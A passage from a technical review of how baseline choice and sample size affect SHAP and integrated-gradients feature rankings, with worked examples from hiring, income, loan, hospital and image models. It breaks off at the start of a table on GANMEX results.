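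The order within the top quartile was less stable than its membership. An identical order has a BLEU score of 1, so an average of 0.478 means that at most 48 percent of pairs of redraws agreed on the full order with 100 baselines. With 1,000 baselines the limit is 66 percent. (These scores need some caution, because in a worked example Yuan and colleagues print an average of 0.25 where their formula gives 0.5.)

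#### The U-shape across quartiles

Both measures were higher in the top and bottom quartiles than in the middle two. With 100 baselines, the Jaccard indices were 0.903, 0.787, 0.832 and 0.950 from the top quartile to the bottom. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the moderately important ones.

For the Jaccard index, though, much of the U-shape follows from how quartiles work. The top and bottom quartiles each have only one boundary that variables can cross, while each middle quartile has two. Under the same assumptions as before, about 29 percent of pairs of redraws exchanged a variable between the top quartile and the one below it, and 15 percent between the bottom quartile and the one above it. For exchanges between the two middle quartiles, estimates from either quartile give about 35 percent. With 1,000 baselines, the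 figures are 19 percent at the top boundary, about 24 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the bottom one.

The top-five set was only a little more stable than the top-ten set. The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top, probably because variables that hardly affect the model have scores with little noise. For example, temperature and haemoglobin had total variances of 0.50 and 1.56 with 100 baselines, compared with 325 for platelet count.

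#### Pooled rankings and single predictions

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one dataset and one model, with only 100 redraws per size. Their rankings also pool all 13,476 patients, which is a more serious limitation for anyone explaining a single prediction.

Pooling scores across patients can hide a lot of noise. Suppose risk rises linearly with age, and an unlucky draw of baselines is two years too old on average. Every patient's score for age is then too low by the same amount. This reduces the absolute value of the score for patients older than the baselines, whose scores are positive, and increases it for younger patients, whose scores are negative. If the two groups are about the same size, the errors nearly cancel in the sum, and the pooled importance of age hardly changes even though every individual score is wrong. The top five features for a single patient may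 therefore be much less stable than the table suggests.

Rankings from different redraws can also agree with one another but differ from the limit ranking, if noise inflates the importance of the same variable in every redraw. To check for this, one could use the whole training set of 31,442 admissions as the background, which Yuan and colleagues mention as an option for users with enough computing resources. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so this would take about 314 times as long as using 100. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a pilot run with 100 baselines and scaling up from there.

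Explaining more predictions does not make up for having too few baselines. A pooled ranking has two sample sizes: the number of predictions explained and the number of baselines used for each explanation. The MIMIC-III experiment fixed the number of predictions, so all of the variation came from the baselines. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varies the predictions and keeps the baselines fixed. It selects the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, fits a linear model to the original model's predictions using only those features, and then resamples the predictions 50 times to see how much the coefficients change. The selected features stay the same throughout.

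Their stability scores ranged from 0.64 for a housing dataset to 0.99 for a power-plant dataset, where 1 means that the coefficients did not change at all. These scores measure how much a summary depends on which predictions went into it. They do not measure the effect of the baselines, or whether the same features would be selected again. If the lender in the earlier example explained ten thousand applicants using the same five past applicants as baselines, resampling the ten thousand would not reveal that five baselines are too few.

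### Choosing baselines instead of drawing them at random

Random samples are often unrepresentative. If half of the lender's past applicants are low earners and half are newcomers, a random sample of four contains two of each only 37.5 percent of the time. Deliberately choosing two of each would give the limit scores exactly with four baselines.

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to real datasets, where the groups are less obvious. Its approach, called "compress then explain", uses kernel thinning, which repeatedly splits a dataset into two closely matching halves and keeps one. The version in the paper reduces n rows to about √n, so 1,000 rows become 32. The otherwise unchanged explanation method then uses the remaining rows as its baselines.

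#### The error bound

Kernel thinning tries to make the maximum mean discrepancy between the full dataset p and the small one q as low as possible. This is the largest difference between their averages for any function h in a certain class:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[h]\big| .$$

A kernel, a measure of similarity between two rows, determines the class of functions. Baniecki and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, so the class consists of smooth functions. If the discrepancy is small, each of these functions has nearly the same average over the few chosen rows as over the whole dataset.

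Their main theoretical result concerns v(S), the average output when the features in S keep their input values and the rest come from the baselines. If the model's output never exceeds C in absolute value, replacing the full dataset with the small one changes v(S) by at most C times the estimated discrepancy. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, so its error is at most 2C times the discrepancy. Two features are therefore certain to be in the right order if their scores differ by more than 4C times the discrepancy.

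The bound has two weaknesses. Its proof replaces the integral of the squared model output with C², which is valid only if the space of possible inputs has a volume of at most 1, as it does when every feature lies between 0 and 1. The bound also applies only to averages of model outputs, whereas expected gradients averages gradients. The case for using kernel thinning with expected gradients therefore depends on experiments.

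#### What the experiments found

Baniecki and colleagues tested kernel thinning on over 50 datasets, using neural networks and boosted decision trees, and repeated each experiment 33 times. They treated the explanation computed with the full validation set as baselines as the correct answer. Where the full set was too large, they used a sample 20 times the size of the compressed one. Their results are therefore more informative than agreement between redraws, which would not reveal an error shared by all the small samples.

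Baniecki and colleagues tested expected gradients on 18 datasets with 32 or more features each. Compared with the same number of random baselines, kernel thinning reduced the mean absolute error of the scores by 35 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40 percent on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and 21 percent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They say kernel thinning needs two to three times fewer baselines for the same error. This fits the first two datasets, where, by the square-root law, getting the same reductions with random baselines would take 2.4 and 2.8 times as many. On CIFAR-10 it would take only about 1.6 times as many.

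The results for top-k sets are more limited. For SHAP values and for SAGE, a related method that ranks features for a model as a whole, the paper also reports what share of the true top features (three or five, depending on the dataset) the estimate found. Kernel thinning improved this share on all five datasets. The paper does not report this measure for expected gradients, and a lower average error over 784 pixels does not guarantee a better top-k set, since the improvement could be mostly in pixels ranked far from the top-k cutoff.

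The experiments also included clustering, with the central point of each cluster as a baseline, which generally gave larger errors than kernel thinning. Yuan and colleagues mention clustering as a way to get a representative background, and the SHAP documentation recommends a version of it for KernelSHAP, but central points can leave out much of the spread in the data. In the comparisons by Baniecki and colleagues, clustering did not consistently match the full distribution better than random sampling.

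Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second on an ordinary computer, while computing KernelSHAP explanations for 9,000 predictions with 128 baselines took half an hour. Methods like KernelSHAP run the model many times for each baseline, so halving the number of baselines saves about half the work.

For expected gradients, there may be an improvement that takes less computation. Baniecki and colleagues used 50 steps to compute the integral for each baseline. The same number of gradient computations would allow 50 times as many random baselines, with one random path point each. Even if each baseline chosen by kernel thinning is as good as three random ones, the random baselines give the smaller error unless the variation along the paths is more than about 16 times the variation between baselines.

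### How many samples people use

Erion and colleagues chose their sample size partly by experiment. They used synthetic data with 1,000 rows and 60 features, some in highly correlated groups of three. They computed expected gradients for all 1,000 rows with different numbers of background samples and compared the scores with those from the full dataset. The average difference had levelled off by 100 to 200 samples, and they used 200 in their benchmarks.

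This was an easy case because the target was a linear function of the features. A network that had learned it well would have almost constant gradients, so the random position on each path would add almost no noise. A photograph classifier can have much more of this noise. The check also measured the average error of the scores, not whether the top features stayed the same.

During training, one draw per example was enough for images, but Erion and colleagues used ten for gene-expression data. In an experiment with only 100 training patients, they used all 100 as baselines.

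Finished explanations typically use 100 to 1,000 baselines. For each number of baselines, the last column of this table gives the smallest gap between two features' scores at which the features can be ranked correctly with a 5 percent risk of error. The gap is measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two scores in a single draw.

| Samples | Where people use or recommend them | Smallest gap |
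|---|---|---|
| 100 | Erion and colleagues, maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10; lower figure in the advice for SHAP's deep-network explainer | 0.16 |
| 200 | Erion and colleagues, maps for larger photographs | 0.12 |
| 500 | *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | Upper figure in the advice for SHAP's deep-network explainer | 0.05 |

The gap between the lender's income and savings scores is 0.06 on this scale, so only 1,000 samples would be enough. The rows are not fully comparable, because a sample in expected gradients is one gradient at one random point on a path, while a sample in SHAP's deep-network explainer is a complete comparison with one baseline. Expected gradients is therefore usually noisier for the same number of samples.

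SHAP's deep-network explainer has no default number of baselines, since users must supply the background data themselves. But Laberge and colleagues wrote in 2023, as quoted by Baniecki and colleagues, that the library's exact and decision-tree explainers choose 100 rows at random if the user supplies more, so an analyst who passes in 10,000 rows may get an average over only 100. Baniecki and colleagues also quote the settings from the original SAGE experiments, which used 512 background samples for three tabular datasets and 128 for MNIST.

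*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples for every method, including integrated gradients with a single baseline. This put expected gradients at a disadvantage because they approach completeness more slowly. The article leaves a comparison across different sample sizes to future work.

None of these experiments measures how the top-k set for a single prediction changes as the number of baselines grows. Yuan and colleagues pool their rankings over patients, Erion and colleagues track average errors, and the article on image baselines tracks the sum of the scores. Baniecki and colleagues run the only experiment with a language model, but they vary which predictions go into a pooled explanation rather than the baselines.

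An analyst can draw such a curve for a particular prediction with almost no extra computation. The analyst saves the scores for each of, say, 1,000 baselines, averages random subsets of 50, 100, 200 and so on, and records how often subsets of each size give the same top-k set as all 1,000. Larger subsets will agree somewhat too often because they make up much of the full set. At 500 out of 1,000, the typical difference from the full average is about 29 percent smaller than the true sampling error, so the curve is more reliable for smaller subsets.

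## Comparisons of different baseline distributions

Different baseline distributions may produce different rankings, even when an analyst averages over so many baselines that each ranking stops changing. This effect is easiest to see without sampling noise. Merrick and Taly give an example with only two yes/no features, so they can compute every score exactly.

### The hiring example

A moving company's hiring model uses two features: whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. It returns 1 (hire) for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. The applicant here is a man who lifts well, so his score is 1. The model treats the two features alike, since swapping them would not change its output.

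Merrick and Taly compute Shapley values for three baseline distributions. The input distribution is the actual mix of applicants, where 90 percent are men and 50 percent are good lifters. The independent marginals keep these two percentages but draw each feature separately, which removes the correlation between them. The uniform distribution makes all four combinations of the two features equally likely. The table shows how each baseline divides the credit and how common it is under each distribution.

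| Baseline | Credit to male | Credit to lifting | Input distribution | Independent marginals | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Woman, good lifter (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Man, poor lifter (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Man, good lifter (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| **Averaged score for male** | | | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
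| **Averaged score for lifting** | | | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

When the baseline is a man who lifts poorly, he differs from the applicant only in lifting, so lifting gets all the credit. When the baseline is a woman who lifts well, being male gets all the credit. Averaged over the input distribution, lifting's score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45.

Two of the four baselines give both features the same credit, so they cannot affect the order. Lifting's lead over male depends only on the other two:

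$$\phi_{\text{lifting}}-\phi_{\text{male}} = P(1,0)-P(0,1) = P(\text{male})-P(\text{good lifter}).$$

The last step adds P(1,1) to both terms. Lifting ranks first by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 because good lifters are rarer than men among the baselines. The independent marginals give the same lead because they keep the same two percentages. If most applicants lifted well and few were men, the same model would rank male first for the same applicant.

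Ten draws from the input distribution almost always rank lifting first. They fail to do so only if none of them is a man who lifts poorly, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Ten draws from the uniform distribution rank lifting first 41 percent of the time and male first 41 percent of the time, with a tie in the remaining 18 percent. An analyst who chose between the distributions by how well their rankings replicate would pick the input distribution, although only the uniform one gives equal scores to two features that the model treats alike. Replication cannot show whether the unequal scores are a fault.

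Some rankings do stay the same whichever distribution is used. Merrick and Taly also consider a model that hires all men and ignores lifting. Lifting scores zero against every baseline, and the score for male is the share of women among the baselines, which is 0.10 with the input distribution or the independent marginals and 0.50 with the uniform distribution. Male therefore ranks first as long as the baselines include any women.

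SHAP values that fill in absent features conditionally break this rule, since they are not averages over a fixed population of baselines. For the model that ignores lifting, they give both features a score of 0.05, because no women in this population lift well. Learning that an applicant is a good lifter therefore reveals that he is a man, and the expected prediction rises from 0.9 to 1. Comparing conditional SHAP values with the averages above means comparing two different games, even when the numbers look similar. (For the model that requires both features, the conditional scores are 0.028 for male and 0.472 for lifting.)

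### Three predictions from real data

Merrick and Taly also changed the baseline distribution for three models trained on real data, each with five features. They explained the bicycle-rental prediction from the earlier example, a surprisingly low predicted chance that a well-educated person earns over $50,000, and the rejection of a high earner's loan application. They do not report top-k overlap, but it can be computed from their scores, which the table below ranks by absolute value.

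| Prediction | Distributions compared | Top feature | Jaccard index of the top-2 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Input and independent marginals | Temperature in both | 1 |
| Bicycle rentals | Input and uniform | Temperature in both | 1 |
| Income | Input and independent marginals | Marital status in both | 0.33 |
| Income | Input and uniform | Marital status with input, capital gain with uniform | 0 |
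| Loan default | All applications and accepted applications | Recently opened accounts in both | 1 |

Two randomly chosen pairs from five features would have an average Jaccard index of 0.3, so the 0.33 for the top-2 sets in the income prediction is about what chance would give. The 0.33 is also uncertain, because it depends on whether relationship status or capital gain ranks second. Their scores differ by only about 0.01, which is about the same as the widest margin of error in the income analysis.

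The change in the top-ranked feature is much too large to be noise. Capital gain, the profit from selling investments, has an attribution of −0.03 with the input distribution and −0.79 with the uniform one. This person has no capital gain, like over 90 percent of people in the data. But a uniform draw from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all the uniform baselines have some capital gain, and the average baseline prediction rises from 0.24 to 0.82. The averaged attribution then mostly explains why this person's predicted chance of a high income is lower than that of imaginary people with large investment profits.

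It takes surprisingly few of these imaginary people to change the leader. If a share ε of the baselines comes from the uniform distribution and the rest from the data, the averaged score is

$$\phi(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon\,\phi_{\text{uniform}}.$$

As ε rises from 0 to 1, the attribution for marital status goes from −0.10 to −0.03, while that for capital gain goes from −0.03 to −0.79. The two are equal in absolute value at an ε of about 0.08, which means replacing roughly one baseline in twelve with a uniform draw.

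In the loan example, by contrast, the top two features keep their places. Merrick and Taly set the threshold so that the lender accepts 15 percent of applications, which means that using only accepted applications discards 85 percent of the baselines. The number of recently opened accounts still ranks first (0.10 against all applications, 0.11 against accepted ones), and the borrower's address still ranks second (0.03 and 0.04). Further down the ranking, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio rise from 0.00 to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These differences are real, since the margins of error are no larger than 0.0007. An analyst would notice the change of distribution only by reporting at least three features.

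These are only three predictions, and Merrick and Taly chose two of them because they looked counter-intuitive. The results show that the top features can change completely, but not how often that happens.

### How much of the distribution must change

The number of baselines that change is a poor guide to whether the ranking will. It also matters how differently the old and new baselines treat the competing features. Suppose feature a leads feature b by Δ on average, and that against individual baselines, old and new, the lead is never below d_min or above d_max. Replacing one baseline with another can reduce the lead for that baseline by at most d_max − d_min. The order therefore cannot reverse as long as the share of baselines replaced is below

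$$\frac{\Delta}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}} .$$

In the hiring example, lifting's lead over male averages 0.4 and ranges from −1 to 1, so lifting stays ahead if less than 20 percent of the baselines change. At exactly 20 percent, the two features can tie, which happens when women who lift well replace men who lift poorly.

The ranking in the lender's model is much less stable, because income's average lead over savings is only 0.5 points and that lead differs by 17 points between the two kinds of baseline. Switching 3 percent of the baselines from low earners to newcomers is enough to put savings first.

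The same pair needed about 782 baselines to rank reliably, also because the lead is small compared with its variation across baselines. A pair of features that needs many draws to separate therefore has at most a weak guarantee that its ranking will survive a change of distribution. Needing few draws does not ensure a strong guarantee. In the hiring example, ten draws are enough to rank the features reliably, but replacing a fifth of the baselines can still remove the lead.

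### Kinds of baseline for tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared more kinds of baseline on more data. They used five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features and four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They classify baselines as static if they are the same for every input and dynamic if they depend on the input, and as deterministic or stochastic according to whether a second run gives the same baseline. The experiments covered six kinds:

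- a constant, such as all zeros
- the observation farthest from the input
- a blurred copy of the input
- a copy of the input with Gaussian noise
- values drawn uniformly from each feature's range
- the expectation over a random sample of training data

Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline by replacing the highest-scoring features with random noise and measuring the drop in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A sharp drop means the attribution had found features the model needed. The uniform and farthest-observation baselines often did little better than a random control. The other four generally did well, though none was consistently best, and all six performed equally well on a credit card fraud dataset.

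The poor result for uniform baselines fits the income example. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws may lie outside the range of realistic data when features are varied, as they usually are in tables. They note that uniform baselines were competitive in an earlier comparison on images.

A difference in F1 is indirect evidence about the top-k set. If two baselines had put the same features on top for every input, masking those features would have lowered F1 by the same amount apart from random noise, so clearly different drops mean that the top features differed. Similar drops are harder to interpret because, when features are correlated, masking two different sets can lower F1 equally. The four successful baselines may therefore have disagreed about the top features.

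Haug and colleagues do not say whether they averaged attributions over several draws of the stochastic baselines. If they used a single draw for each input, some of the uniform baseline's poor performance could be sampling noise. The constant and the farthest observation are single baselines, so they involve no averaging. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of baseline matters for tabular data, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the distribution from which averaged baselines are drawn.

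### Recent comparisons of single baselines

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) directly reports the overlap of top-k sets, though for single baselines. It applies integrated gradients to a measure of a whole population, such as how much attention a topic attracts on the social network Bluesky. The features are people, and the scores estimate how much each account contributed. Each account has three values, calculated by adding one to its counts of followers, posts on the topic and replies received, then taking logarithms. The attention measure is log(1 + abc), where a, b and c are the averages of these values over all accounts.

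The baseline test used samples of 10,000 accounts, five random seeds and a technology topic. The top-10 and top-100 sets were identical (Jaccard indices of 1.00) whether the baseline was all zeros or the average account. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was about 1.00 over all the accounts.

This agreement follows almost automatically from the formula. The attention measure depends on the accounts only through three averages, so one more unit of posting has the same effect whichever account it comes from. For an account with values a_i, b_i and c_i on a given day, let

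$$s_i=\frac{a_i}{a}+\frac{b_i}{b}+\frac{c_i}{c}.$$

With the zero baseline, the account's score is proportional to s_i. With that day's average account as the baseline, it is proportional to s_i − 3. Subtracting 3 from every account's s_i cannot change the order. The study adds scores over 14 days, however, and the two rankings could differ slightly because the scale factors vary from day to day. The appendix describes a ranking by absolute score, but the near-perfect correlation suggests that the study used signed scores, since absolute values would reverse the order of accounts with negative scores.

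Although the two baselines give the same ranking, the scores add up to the whole attention measure with the zero baseline and to zero with the average account. The second total is zero because replacing every account with the average one leaves the three averages unchanged. The same ranking can therefore result from two different comparisons, and the agreement here is better evidence about the formula than about how robust attributions usually are.

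A third baseline used each account's own first-day values. Compared with either of the other two, it gave a Jaccard index of 0.92 for the top ten accounts but only 0.32 for the top hundred, so the top-100 sets shared about 48 accounts. Kendall's τ was 0.08. Checking only the top ten would have missed nearly all of this disagreement. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* explains the difference by day-to-day fluctuations in a one-day snapshot. But with a first-day baseline, attributions also reflect change instead of level, so an account with a large, steady following gets no credit for its followers.

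*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tests twelve alternatives to a black-image baseline on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101. The results for constant images stayed close to those for the black image, while the results for other kinds of baseline differed more.

Their finding may not apply to ordinary integrated gradients, because the method of Myana and colleagues uses the baseline differently. At each step along the path from the baseline to the input, it divides the change in output among the pixels:

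$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i=\int \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(\nabla f)^2}{\tau}\right)df .$$

The softmax turns the squared gradients into positive weights that sum to 1, and a larger τ makes the weights more even. The formula has no factor x_i − x′_i, so a pixel can receive credit even if it has the same value in the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients has this factor, so it always gives zero credit to black pixels when the baseline is black and to white pixels when the baseline is white. Without the factor, this method could be less sensitive to the choice of constant baseline.

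Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other attribution methods still hold because every method used the same baseline. That makes the comparison fair for a black-image baseline, but a different baseline could change which method does best.

In climate science, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones et al., 2026) trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, x, y and z. Integrated gradients and SHAP both ranked y as the most important input overall. Both methods used the system's mean state as their only baseline, so their agreement does not show whether the ranking would hold with other baselines.

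The study also includes methods with a built-in baseline, such as multiplying each input by its gradient, which implicitly compares the input with zero. Higgs and colleagues used the system's known equations to calculate a reference explanation for each family of methods. The sizes of the scores generally correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for the other family. The two families differ in their formulas as well as their baselines, so the low correlations cannot be attributed to the baselines alone.

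Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) that isolates the effect of the baseline. A network estimated the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions for the 2022 estimate highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans instead. With a map for 2025, which was 0.3°C warmer, the scores were small everywhere. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results with the same baseline, so in this case the baseline mattered much more than the method.

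The average map for 1850–1880 is still a single baseline. Averaging the attributions for the 31 separate years could give a different result, just as the lender's average applicant gave a different ranking from the averaged attribution.

None of these comparisons involves attributions for a language model's output. *Attributing Emergence* proposes its method for simulated societies of language-model agents, but its baseline test used records of Bluesky accounts.

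### Measuring the overlap between two distributions

An analyst can often compare two averaged rankings without computing any new attributions, by putting new weights on saved single-baseline scores. If the saved baselines x′_1, …, x′_n came from a distribution P, the averaged attribution for another distribution Q is approximately

$$\hat\phi_Q=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\phi(x'_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{Q(x'_j)}{P(x'_j)} .$$

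For the lender with equal numbers of low earners and newcomers, giving each newcomer three times the weight of a low earner reproduces the ranking for the other mix of applicants. Averaging over only accepted loans is even simpler, because rejected applications get a weight of zero. But this leaves only about 150 of every 1,000 baselines, so the standard error grows.

Reweighting cannot add baselines missing from the original sample. The input distribution in the hiring example contains no women who lift well, so no set of weights can turn it into the uniform distribution. If a dataset has almost no people with large capital gains, a reweighted average would depend heavily on those few people. In both cases the analyst needs new baselines.

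Sampling noise can also make two distributions look more different than they are. In the hospital data that Yuan and colleagues used, two independent samples of 100 baselines from the same distribution had an average top-quartile Jaccard index of 0.903. An index of 0.90 between two different distributions would therefore not suggest that the choice of distribution mattered.

A fair test draws two independent samples of baselines from each distribution, then compares the overlap of top-k sets within each distribution with the overlap between distributions. As the samples grow, the overlap within each distribution approaches 1, unless features tie exactly at the top-k boundary. The overlap between distributions approaches that of their limit rankings, which is about zero for the top two features in the income example.

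## What single baselines show that the average conceals

Even with one fixed distribution and hardly any sampling noise, the averaged ranking may differ from the ranking against every individual baseline. Suppose a model's output is A + 0.6B + C, and all three features are 1 in the input. In half of the baselines, A and B are 0 and C is 1. In the other half, A is 1 and B and C are 0.

| Comparison | A | B | C |
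|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of baseline | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second kind of baseline | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B has the highest average attribution, but it ranks second against every individual baseline, behind either A or C. B comes first in a sample's average when each kind of baseline makes up more than 40 percent of the sample. This happens in about 58 percent of samples of 25 baselines, 94 percent of samples of 100 and more than 99.99 percent of samples of 400. An analyst who reran the explanation with fresh baselines to check it would become more confident that B matters most, though this is true only of the average.

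### When positive and negative scores cancel

Averages can conceal even more when a feature's scores differ in sign. In a linear model, a feature with weight w_i scores w_i(x_i − x′_i) against a single baseline. If μ_i is the feature's mean among the baselines, the average score and the average absolute score are

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i]=w_i(x_i-\mu_i),\qquad \mathbb{E}|\phi_i|=|w_i|\,\mathbb{E}|x_i-x'_i| .$$

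In a linear model, a feature whose value equals its baseline mean gets an average attribution of zero, however large its weight. Suppose a health model adds half a point of risk per year of age, the patient is 50, and four baselines have ages 30, 40, 60 and 70. Age then scores 10, 5, −5 and −10, which averages 0. If blood pressure scores 2 against every baseline, it ranks above age in the averaged attribution, even though age has the larger absolute score in all four comparisons. Averaging the absolute scores instead gives 7.5 for age and 2 for blood pressure, so age ranks first.

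Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The average signed score measures how much age contributes to the gap between this patient's risk and the average risk, which is nothing here because the patient's age is average. The average absolute score measures how much age typically contributes, in either direction, to the difference in risk between this patient and one other person. Average absolute scores do not sum across features to any gap in output, and the score for age can be large merely because the other people's ages vary a lot. Taking the absolute value after averaging does not give this second measure, because the positive and negative scores have already cancelled.

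A common single baseline has the same effect. According to *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), the standard baseline is all zeros, which is the average input when the features are standardized. Any feature at its mean then gets an attribution of zero, even in a nonlinear model.

Comparing with the mean also has an advantage, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, gender gets no credit for whichever group the dataset codes as 0, but with the mean as the baseline, the coding doesn't affect gender's credit.

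Averaging absolute scores requires an accurate score for each baseline. If the gradient is positive on the first half of a path and equally negative on the second half, the exact score is zero, but every draw of expected gradients has a large absolute value. Averaging those absolute values would make the feature look important because of noise along the path.

Even the score for a single baseline can hide a cancellation. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a Shapley value is an average over subsets of the other features, so a feature that scores zero may still contribute. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. The baseline has both switches off, and the input has both on. Turning on a switch adds 1 to the output if the other is still off and subtracts 1 if the other is already on, so both switches score zero against this baseline.

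### Three predictions broken down by baseline

Merrick and Taly warn that averages can hide attributions with opposite signs, as in their bicycle-rental example. The model predicted 210 rentals for an hour beginning at 9 p.m. The attribution to the hour of the day averaged only 3 across the baselines, but this feature had the largest attribution by absolute value against more than 60 percent of the individual baselines.

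To find out which baselines disagreed, they computed the attributions against each baseline and clustered them with k-means. K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average. Each of the five groups below therefore contains baselines that give similar explanations of the same prediction.

| Share of baselines | Average prediction for the group | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
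|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 | 3 | −1 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 | 9 | −1 |
| All baselines | 151 | 3 | 47 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The hour explains most of why the prediction is higher than in the first group and lower than in the last. The first group probably contains mostly night-time baselines, and the last mostly rush-hour ones. The weighted average of the absolute values in the hour's column is 95. Any cancellation between positive and negative scores within the groups could only have lowered that figure, so the hour's average absolute score over all the baselines must be at least 95.

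The top-ranked feature can differ even between baselines in the same group. The hour has the largest absolute score in three of the five groups, which together contain 51 percent of the baselines, but it ranks first against more than 60 percent of individual baselines. The hour therefore ranks first against at least 9 percent of baselines that belong to a group in which temperature leads.

#### Rare and uninformative baselines

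The income model gave a well-educated person a predicted chance of about 6 percent of earning over $50,000. On average, marital status ranked first at −0.10, while education scored −0.01 and capital gain −0.03. The groups behind those averages differ widely:

- For 55.3 percent of the baselines, the average prediction was 0.04 and no feature's average score exceeded 0.02 in absolute value. These people resemble the person being explained, and Merrick and Taly call them irrelevant references.
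- For 28 percent, marital status ranked first at −0.21, and education raised the prediction by 0.08.
- For 10.2 percent, marital status ranked first at −0.28, and education lowered the prediction by 0.15.
- For 4.4 percent, capital gain scored −0.70 and ranked first.
- For 2.1 percent, education scored −0.47 and ranked first.

Capital gain's average is only −0.03 because nearly all of it comes from the 4.4 percent of baselines with very high predicted incomes. Education's average is also small, but because its positive and negative scores cancel. Leaving out the irrelevant baselines would roughly double the larger averages but would not change which three features rank highest.

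#### Agreement on the leader but not the runner-up

The loan model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a high-income applicant. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest score in all five groups, so its first place does not depend on averaging. The applicant's address ranked second overall, at 0.03, but by absolute value it ranked second in only one group, which held 28.5 percent of the baselines. Debt-to-income ratio ranked second in three groups, which together held 53.8 percent. Its scores in those groups were 0.04, −0.05 and −0.06, and its overall average was 0.00.

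Merrick and Taly compared this applicant with accepted applications only, so they chose the baselines by the lender's decision before looking at any attributions, whereas k-means grouped the baselines by their attributions. An advantage of using accepted applications is that an applicant can immediately understand the comparison.

### Baselines chosen for one comparison

Sometimes the person asking for an explanation already has a particular comparison in mind. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that run a forecasting model twice and want to know which inputs changed the result. The natural baseline is the first run. A broad baseline distribution would explain the gap between the second run and an expected forecast rather than the gap between the two runs.

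In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used DeepSHAP to explain a neural network's prediction of death within fifteen years for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as baselines, age and sex had a large influence. With only older men as baselines, sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen et al. explain that being active is more of an advantage among older people, who are less active than the general population.

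Chen and colleagues selected the older men by hand for this patient. They then propose choosing baselines more systematically by applying k-means to age and sex. The resulting groups are easy to describe, unlike those from clustering on attributions, but this method also guarantees that age and sex will matter less within each group. They consider this desirable because patients cannot change either one. However, it would hide the answer from someone checking whether the model relies heavily on sex.

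#### GANMEX

An image classifier may call a picture an apple because the object is round, but roundness does not explain why it chose apple over orange. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) uses this example to argue for class-targeted baselines, which belong to the class the user wants to rule out. The ideal baseline is a realistic image that the classifier assigns to that class and that otherwise differs from the input as little as possible. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, for instance, the baseline would be a 6 with the same C-shaped stroke as the input, but without the top-right corner and with the lower loop completed.

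Shih and colleagues create these images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They modify an existing system, StarGAN, in two ways. They use the classifier being explained to check whether a generated image belongs to the target class, and they add a penalty for unnecessary differences from the input. When a separately trained network checked the class instead, randomizing the explained classifier's weights hardly changed the attribution maps, so the maps were not specific to that classifier. Without the penalty, the system could turn a red digit green, although colour was irrelevant to the class.

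To test attributions against known answers, they used images of a bedroom or a bamboo forest with a pizza or a stop sign pasted on, and treated each combination as a class. When two classes differ only in the object, the attribution should fall on the object. They divided the average absolute attribution score per pixel in the region the classes share by the average in the region where the classes differ, so lower is better.

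| Baseline | Classes differ in object | Classes differ in scene |
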